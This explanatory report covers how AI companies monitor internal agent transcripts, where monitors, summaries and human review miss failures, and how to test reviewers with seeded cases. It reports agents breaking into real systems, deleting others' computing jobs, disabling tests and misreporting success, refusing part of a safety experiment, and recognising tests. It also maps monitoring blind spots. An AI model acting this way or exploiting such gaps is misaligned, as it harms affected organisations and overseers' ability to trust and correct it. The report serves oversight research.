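Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI monitors to search the transcripts of agents working inside each company, and people read only a tiny share of these transcripts.

These companies worry most about sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines this as an AI model exploiting its access to an organisation's systems, or tampering with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic also monitors for deception of users, weakened security and attempts to make an agent's activity harder to observe.

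### From transcript to reviewer

Anthropic published a fuller description of its monitoring in August 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes it at length. The search happens after the agents have acted, so it can reveal a harmful action but not prevent it. It has four steps:

1. Two monitors, both Claude models, read transcripts or samples of them. One reads only what the agent produced, and the other also reads the material the agent was given.
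2. A filter removes common kinds of false alarm.
3. A summarising tool picks out the most concerning of the remaining flags.
4. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and pass on any that need action.

Pistillo and colleagues calculated what share of transcripts people read. If the monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, 100,000 flags a week means they cover 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People read one flag in 2,000, and therefore one transcript in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one and ten in every 100,000 of its agents' coding transcripts go to a person for review.

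Monitors don't cover everything either. In July 2026, Anthropic's first monitor covered all the relevant output from the most common agent software. The second covered a quarter of the coding-agent actions that might have serious effects, but only 0.2% for other internal use of tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

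### Why people read so little

Developers argue that there is far too much material for people to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues this about material from Anthropic's customers, and adds that having staff read conversations no monitor has flagged could invade those customers' privacy.

The argument from volume is clearly right that people can't read every transcript. Reading 50 million transcripts at five minutes each, roughly the fastest pace American rules allow for cervical slides, would take more than four million hours. Anthropic would need over 100,000 full-time reviewers.

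It is a weaker argument for stopping at 50 transcripts. Reading all 100,000 flags at that pace would take about 210 full-time reviewers, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Even if each transcript took 50 minutes, as code reviews did for OpenAI's contractors, one person could read 50 in about a week. But reviewers who read every flag would see almost only false alarms, and the prevalence effect suggests that they would miss more of the real failures.

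Monitors are also fast. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week.

A sudden rise in flags could cause much longer delays. Pistillo's team calculates that 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear at 50 a week. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of those flags would concern the same event and the company could assign more people in an emergency.

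### What a summary can lose

The summarising tool uses hierarchical summarisation, or summarising summaries. Sumers and colleagues developed this method to monitor customers who let Claude operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, rating how harmful the activity seems and citing the interactions that support its conclusions.

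This can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single interaction. One click on a website could be part of an ordinary software test, but thousands of similar clicks could be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The model can also flag harms that its instructions don't specifically cover. In Anthropic's monitoring, for example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Each round of summarising also removes detail. An agent might spend several hours repairing a set of software tests and delete one that would have exposed a fault. "The agent repaired the tests" is a fair summary of nearly all its work, but it omits the deletion, the one action that matters. A second summary, covering hundreds of sessions, might omit the repair as well.

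Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These are good results, but a high average doesn't rule out failures on the rare cases that matter. If five of 1,000 interactions were dangerous and the summaries left out the danger in all five, 99.5% of the summaries could still be complete. Anthropic's sample included deliberate attempts at misuse, so it was a harder test than ordinary traffic.

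Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the second-level reports is harder to measure. Reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it suggested harmful use, read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This is a good way to catch a report that exaggerates harm, but it doesn't help when a report makes harmful activity look harmless, because the reviewer then has no reason to open the original interactions.

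### Ten failures in one week

Losses compound from one step to the next. In a hypothetical week, agents commit ten serious failures, and the monitors read all ten transcripts. The monitors flag eight, the filtering and summarising steps keep four of those, and the reviewer recognises three.

| Step | Failures that reach it | Failures it passes on | Share kept | Found in the end if this step made no mistakes |
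|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 10 | 8 | 80% | 3.8 |
| Filtering and summarising | 8 | 4 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Human reviewer | 4 | 3 | 75% | 4.0 |
| Whole chain | 10 | 3 | 30% | – |

The monitors' sensitivity is 80%, but the company finds only 30% of the failures. Perfect monitors would increase the number found by less than one a week, whereas perfect filtering would double it. If the monitors read only half of the ten transcripts, the company would find one or two failures, even though a test of the monitors would still show 80% sensitivity.

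The filtering step loses the most failures in this example, but reviewers could hardly work without it. If they picked 50 of the 100,000 flags at random, they would see one of the eight flagged failures about once every five years. With the filter, they see four a week. AutoPap also left out many of the misread cervical smears but found far more of them than random selection did. The important question is how many of the four discarded failures reviewers would find if they read 100 or 500 transcripts a week instead of 50.

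### A form of triage

This chain resembles triage more than it does the other arrangements in medical screening. Usually no reviewer looks at a transcript that Anthropic's monitors haven't flagged, whereas at least one person examined every case with CAD, in cervical rescreening and even in the Swedish MASAI trial.

The closest precedent is FocalPoint's "no further review" label for cervical slides. Researchers could count the lesions on slides with that label because people had also examined the slides. Anthropic has no such second review of the millions of transcripts that its monitors clear each week.

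Triage makes the reviewer's task easier. In the example, four of the 50 transcripts that people read (8%) contain a serious failure, whereas only 0.5% of mammograms show cancer. But if agents commit only one serious failure a month, reviewers will read more than 200 transcripts for every one that contains a serious failure, even if the filter misses none.

Employees who use agents can also notice problems as they work, and Anthropic lists this informal monitoring among its safeguards. Claude once declined to do part of a safety experiment that involved inventing new ways to make models misbehave. According to thezvi, Anthropic found out three days later, when somebody reviewed the experiment's notebook by hand. This kind of check requires people to look closely at what their agents produce, which they are less likely to do as they each run more agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running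 at any one time in August 2026.

### What the companies have tested

Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harmful actions a dangerous model might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published results how well the whole monitoring process works. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a person.

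OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. CAD looked just as good in Gilbert's British study when it was tested only on cancers that readers had already found.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four measurements. The table compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed.

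| Measurement | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Share of model output that monitors read, for each type of use | Anthropic gives sampling rates for several types of use; OpenAI says it monitors "most" settings |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic reports large losses at the filtering stage |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers recognise and escalate | Neither company has published a figure |
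| Time between an attack and its detection | Anthropic gives a typical delay for human review; OpenAI gives times for individual incidents |

GovAI's fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, since otherwise the detection rates mean little. The resemblance is difficult to check because companies have few real attacks for comparison.

Anthropic's August report partly answers GovAI's criticism. According to thezvi, the second stage, which includes the filter and the summarising tool, cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true problems the monitors had caught. The 50% loss in the worked example is therefore realistic, and may be too low for some kinds of failure.

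Anthropic's earlier test gave a better result, as four of five planted transcripts reached researchers. With only five cases, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

Outsiders have also tested parts of these systems. Apollo Research, the organisation behind Pistillo's report, inserted failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts to measure which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers missed. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones. Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is.

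Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who read the flags. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo's team proposes planting known flaws to measure how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

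The closest evidence on human review comes from Shenoy's auditors, who caught 51% of the sabotage in a test where sabotage was common and they knew to look for it. Anthropic's researchers may do better because they know their own systems well, or worse because most of what they read is harmless. If the reviewer in the worked example also caught 51%, they would recognise two failures instead of three.

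### A search through 133 million exchanges

In 2026, Anthropic had to search a large body of past conversations that its bioweapon filters had not screened. The company uses these filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access during that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to go back through the conversations directly.

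It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | – |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

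The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a handful covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasoned that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

Reading all 62 unexplained transcripts was the right choice, and it settles whether those flags were false alarms. The random sample of 30 from the 378 red-teaming transcripts is less conclusive. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, so some conversations that looked like tests could have been real attempts. If 19 of the 378 were real attempts, the sample would still have about a one in five chance of containing none of them.

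Staff look for misuse by reading the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, so they can't tell how much misuse it missed. The red-teaming conversations include many deliberate requests for harmful biological content, and counting how many of these the model flagged and how many it missed could help Anthropic estimate this. Real misuse may be subtler than a red-teamer's request, so the result would probably be an upper limit on the model's sensitivity.

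The search also covered only a gap that Anthropic had already discovered. The company said that finding this gap made it more likely that similar problems existed.

### Failures that nobody flagged

Most of what Anthropic knows about failures outside its normal review comes from incidents it discovered later. In some cybersecurity tests, Claude models were supposed to work in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests where this could have happened and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search left out another set of transcripts from tests in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August 2026, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

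These incidents are the nearest equivalent to interval cancers, which show what a screening programme has missed. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in traffic of which monitors sampled only 0.2%. A more sensitive monitor would have made little difference there, because the main problem was coverage.

Coverage was also the problem when an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Neither that agent nor the ones it started were monitored. One of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, and Anthropic found out from the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

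Better coverage alone would not have caught every break-in. When Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the known break-ins, they missed the one it considers most worrying, by Claude Mythos 5, because they classified the model's actions as causing no real harm. Separate systems that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, so a company does not have to rely only on searching afterwards.

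After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This search is the best evidence so far about transcripts that nobody had flagged, and it suggests that break-ins of this severity were very rare.

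However, a search that finds all four known cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as 40%, and new cases may be harder to recognise than ones the searchers already knew about. The initial scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that altered the results of a safety experiment without leaving the company's own network.

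## How should AI-assisted review for rare failures be designed and tested?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of the people who read flagged transcripts, so a company that wants to improve this step has to borrow from fields that have measured their reviewers. Medical screening offers several ways to divide the work between person and machine. Airports and clinical laboratories have long tested their staff with seeded cases, known problems secretly placed among ordinary cases.

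### A verdict before the AI's view

Volunteers in Kunar's study missed fewer cancers when they judged each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. Vara's safety net in Germany was also activated only after the radiologist had made a judgment.

In transcript review, the reviewer would read the agent's actions and record a verdict before opening the monitor's explanation. This verdict would be only partly independent, because reviewers know that a monitor has already flagged nearly every transcript they get. The extra step would also take time, leaving reviewers able to read fewer transcripts. In Kunar's experiment, sensitivity rose from 71% to 79%, so if reviewers read over about 10% fewer transcripts, they could find fewer failures overall. They would miss fewer failures if they skipped only the least suspicious transcripts. But Kunar's volunteers spent about a second on each image,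 so the gain for transcripts could be quite different.

A quicker option is to show reviewers the actions the monitor flagged but hide its conclusion. Showing evidence without a verdict helped new raters in the Google DeepMind experiment, but not experienced ones. This approach would help least when the failure is something the agent left out.

Reviewers should also look at what an agent did before reading the agent's account of it. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's report on its break-in incidents. A monitor that could read Claude's reasoning, which treated the environment as simulated, flagged about 1% of Claude's actions. When it saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Nobody has tested whether reading an agent's reasoning affects human reviewers as strongly.

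Reviewers should still see the agent's reasoning, because it sometimes reveals the failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway. Reviewers can use both kinds of evidence by reading the actions first and the reasoning second.

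### A second look at cleared transcripts

AutoPap found overlooked smears by choosing which slides to recheck from those that people had passed. At Anthropic, monitors and filters do most of the clearing, so a second look is most useful for the cases they clear. In the earlier example, the filtering step discards four real failures. If a different filter ranked two of them in its top 50, reading those 50 as well would give reviewers a chance to catch both.

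The extra filter is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, and two filters built on the same model may also share blind spots with each other. Giving only one filter access to the agent's reasoning is a simple way to make them differ.

A second person could also reread the flags that the first reviewer dismissed. At about 50 reads a week, this adds little work, but it can't recover failures missed at earlier stages.

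Targeted rereading can't replace a random sample for estimating how common errors are. At one state cytology laboratory, according to CDC, rereading found borderline or worse results in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears, 1.5% of negatives from high-risk women, and 13.6% of negatives from the five years before a woman's serious diagnosis.

### Random reads of unflagged transcripts

American cytology laboratories must include a random sample in their rescreening, and other fields run similar checks. According to *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance*, a South Korean centre retests a random selection of the bacterial samples that each participating laboratory has analysed, taking about 5% and at least five. Random checks use real cases, so nobody has to invent a realistic failure.

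Random samples work well for finding common errors and badly for rare ones. If a share *p* of transcripts contains a failure, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, the highest failure rate that is still plausible when a sample contains no failures. The table is based on five minutes of review per transcript and 50 million transcripts a week, the low end of the estimate for Anthropic.

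| Random reads with no failure | Rate still plausible | Failures a week at that rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% | about 3 million | 4 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300,000 | 42 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 2,500 hours |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 reads in which reviewers find no failure. That is more than a year's work for one person, and a rate below that limit could still mean thousands of failures a week. These limits assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, as the auditors of sabotaged research did, the limits double.

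Random reading is much more useful when misbehaviour is as common as Zhang found. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. At that rate, a random sample of 50 sessions has a 64% chance of including at least one severe case of a given type, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

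A company can make better use of its reading time by sampling risky systems more heavily. If it reads one in 1,000 transcripts from its most sensitive systems and one in a million elsewhere, it has to count each failure from the first group as 1,000 and each failure from the second as a million when estimating the total. It could also have a slower, more thorough AI examine 30,000 random transcripts and have people read the ones it flags, but the result would then depend on how many failures the AI detects.

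### Scores and a limit on false flags

Graded marks helped volunteers slightly in one experiment, but a low score may also falsely reassure reviewers. The safest use of a score is probably to decide what order to read transcripts in and how long to spend on each. If reviewers see the score, they also need to know how often flags with that score turn out to be real, since radiologists who had to work this out themselves greatly overestimated the chance of cancer. The company can learn these rates only from flags it has fully investigated, and has to recheck them when it changes the monitor or the agents.

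Limiting false flags keeps reviewers from getting into the habit of dismissing every flag. Reviewers could manage PRAIM's roughly ten false alerts for each cancer, but not CAD's thousands of false marks. The studies don't show how many false flags, between those extremes, lead reviewers to start dismissing true ones.

The limit excludes some real failures from review. Suppose reviewers get 100 flags a week, five of them real, and recognise 60% of the real ones, so they find three. If the company halves the number of flags and loses one real failure, reviewers must recognise 75% of the remaining four to still find three. Every few months, reviewers could read some flags from below the cut-off to check how many real failures the limit excludes. The limit should apply to each reviewer, so that when flags surge, the company assigns more reviewers instead of making the same people read faster.

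### Fictitious weapons on airport screens

*Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests screeners by projecting fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of passengers' real bags. Managers check the results every month, and any screener who finds less than a target percentage must take more training. The projections are also meant to keep screeners alert and give them practice with items they rarely see.

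TSA staff use the results to edit the library of images. They may replace an item that most screeners find, and check whether one that most screeners miss is unrealistically hard. This improves the practice, but it also means a change in the average score could come from the images rather than the screeners.

The auditors found that the records were incomplete, with nearly 14% of airports reporting no results in fiscal year 2013. The projection software did not work with some new X-ray machines, so it stayed off for long periods. Some older machines could not upload results automatically, and TSA had no procedure for checking which airports had failed to send them. According to a later update to GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA began making a monthly list of airports with missing data. TSA also concluded that the projections help keep screeners vigilant but are a poor guide to what training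 they need. TSA keeps the detection rates secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the projections work.

TSA also ran about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. In 2015 a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local TSA staff had run them. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

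TSA then sent teams from outside the airports to check the local results. In 2019, GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* reported that these teams still measured lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers did, and that the gap was larger than TSA's own standard allowed. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The two sets of results agreed much more closely for checked baggage, perhaps because screeners there don't see who brought the bag.

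A separate TSA office took more care. It told the airport's security director about a test only shortly before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly. It also decided in advance which results it would exclude.

Secret tests don't help if they cover the wrong threats. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for approved passengers. The next year, only one of the 30 scenarios in the ordinary covert tests involved such a lane. Tests also don't help if nobody acts on the results. In 2019, GAO found that TSA's process for dealing with weaknesses exposed by the more careful office had not yet resolved any. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent undercover audit that raised serious concerns about checkpoints. Five months later, the agency had still not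 responded to it.

### Disguised samples in clinical laboratories

American clinical laboratories have to pass proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose true values the organiser knows but does not reveal. In most programmes, the staff know which samples are tests.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, measured how much difference this makes. They disguised test samples as blood from ordinary patients and sent them to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received the same material openly. A result was acceptable if it came within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. Laboratories gave unacceptable results for 17.7% of the disguised samples but only 4.5% of the open ones.

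In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the open test overall but would have failed the disguised one. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter medically and suggested occasional disguised tests to discourage special treatment. The gap could be larger in transcript review, where a person who suspects a test can read more slowly and skeptically.

Tests that reviewers know are tests can still expose bad performance. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares the tests in forensic laboratories to checking a measuring instrument, where failing undermines any claim to accuracy but passing does not guarantee accurate work in the field. Similarly, a low detection rate on seeded transcripts is strong evidence of a problem, while a high rate is only weak evidence of safety.

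### Planting failures among transcripts

Apollo Research has proposed a similar test for AI companies. Under the plan from Pistillo and colleagues, a company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all its agents' activity and measure the share that neither the monitors nor the people identify. The researchers also suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for people, to see how many the people reject.

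Planting flaws in all traffic exposes gaps in monitoring, because any flaw planted in unmonitored traffic counts as a miss. Tests confined to monitored traffic can't find these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found two at Anthropic, whose monitoring left out all calls to subagents (agents started by another agent) and traffic from outside its coding agent, Claude Code. At OpenAI, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

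A single miss rate doesn't show which step failed, so the company also needs to record how far each seeded case gets. If only 40% of seeded cases reach reviewers, as in the earlier example, the company has to plant 300 for reviewers to see 120. It could instead put some directly into the reviewers' queue. Five seeded cases a week among 50 transcripts would provide 120 in about six months.

But if real failures turn up only once a month, reviewers would then see more than 20 planted failures for every real one. They might assume that any alarming transcript is a test. To avoid this, the company should have reviewers report every case in the usual way and tell them only afterwards which ones it planted. Planting so many failures would also weaken the prevalence effect, so reviewers might catch a larger share of the planted failures than they would of truly rare ones.

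The test also needs harmless transcripts that look suspicious. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

The airport results are a good reason to let outsiders run the tests. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent operating without permission. Even preparing material for outsiders can help. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its search for break-ins had missed.

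### How many cases a comparison needs

To find out whether an AI aid helps, a company could give one group of reviewers the aid and another group no aid, then compare the share of failures each group catches. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor of 7.85 in the sample-size formula gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By this formula, distinguishing 70% detection from 85% takes about 120 seeded cases per group. Researchers don't simply wait for real cases because demonstrating a rise from five to six real failures found per 1,000 cases would take about 86,000 cases per group. At 50 transcripts a week, each group would need 33 years to read them.

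The figure of 120 holds only if the results are independent, but one reviewer's results tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judges *m* seeded cases, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With 12 cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so each group needs about 250 cases and 21 reviewers. Using more reviewers with fewer cases each would reduce the number of cases needed. A company with only a few reviewers can measure how well those people do, but can't say much about reviewers in general.

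### Estimating what two reviews both missed

Two independent reviews of the same transcripts can give an estimate of the failures that neither found:

missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both.

Suppose A finds 30 real failures and B finds 25, with 15 in common. B caught half of A's 30, so B probably also caught half of the failures that A missed. B found ten of those, which implies that A missed 20 in total and that neither found the other ten. The Montreal cytology laboratory corrected its miss rate with essentially the same calculation.

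The estimate is badly wrong when some failures are harder to spot than others. For example, each reviewer might catch 90% of 50 obvious failures and 10% of 50 subtle ones. The reviewers work separately, and their misses are unrelated within each kind.

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Found only by A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Found only by B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
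| Missed by both | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The formula gives 9 × 9 ÷ 41, or about two missed failures, when there are 41. Double reading of mammograms in Denmark shows an error of similar size. The published counts imply that about 301 cancers were found by both readers, 78 by one reader alone and 55 by the other alone. The formula therefore gives about 14 cancers that both missed, but follow-up revealed at least 144. Some of those were probably invisible on the mammogram, which makes them the most extreme examples of hard-to-spot cases.

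The estimate is also too low if one reviewer sees the other's verdict and copies it. It is too high if the two look for different kinds of failure, or if some of their finds are false alarms. When both reviewers find few of the same failures, one more or one fewer shared find can change the estimate greatly.

A person who reads only the transcripts the monitor flags can't serve as the second reviewer, because they can't find what the monitor missed. A company could instead run two differently built monitors on the same random set of transcripts and have people check everything either one flags. Both monitors would probably miss the subtlest failures, so the company should treat the result as a minimum.

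### Where the medical comparison breaks down

AI companies have no equivalent of a cancer registry to reveal the failures they missed. Seeded cases and double reviews partly make up for this, but they cannot be used to count real failures of a kind that no reviewer or monitor recognises.

The failures also change over time. Radiologists can learn from decades of earlier cancers, but each new model may fail in ways that earlier models did not, so practicing on past incidents may not prepare reviewers for new ones.

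Realistic seeded cases are also harder to make. Evans and colleagues could insert mammograms of real cancers into a clinic's work, but somebody usually has to write a dangerous transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only failures that somebody noticed.

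Unlike a tumour, an AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic notes this risk and found signs of such awareness in some of its own test runs. It chose its main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention being in a test, though a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. Planted transcripts avoid part of this problem because the agent's actions are already fixed, but an AI monitor might recognise a planted transcript and examine it more strictly than usual.

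Finally, agent failures can come in clusters, whereas one woman's cancer doesn't make cancer more likely in the next woman screened. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so a single fault can produce many failures within hours. A random sample from last month that contained no failures is weak evidence about the week after a new model arrives, so the company has to repeat its tests whenever the agents or their monitors change.
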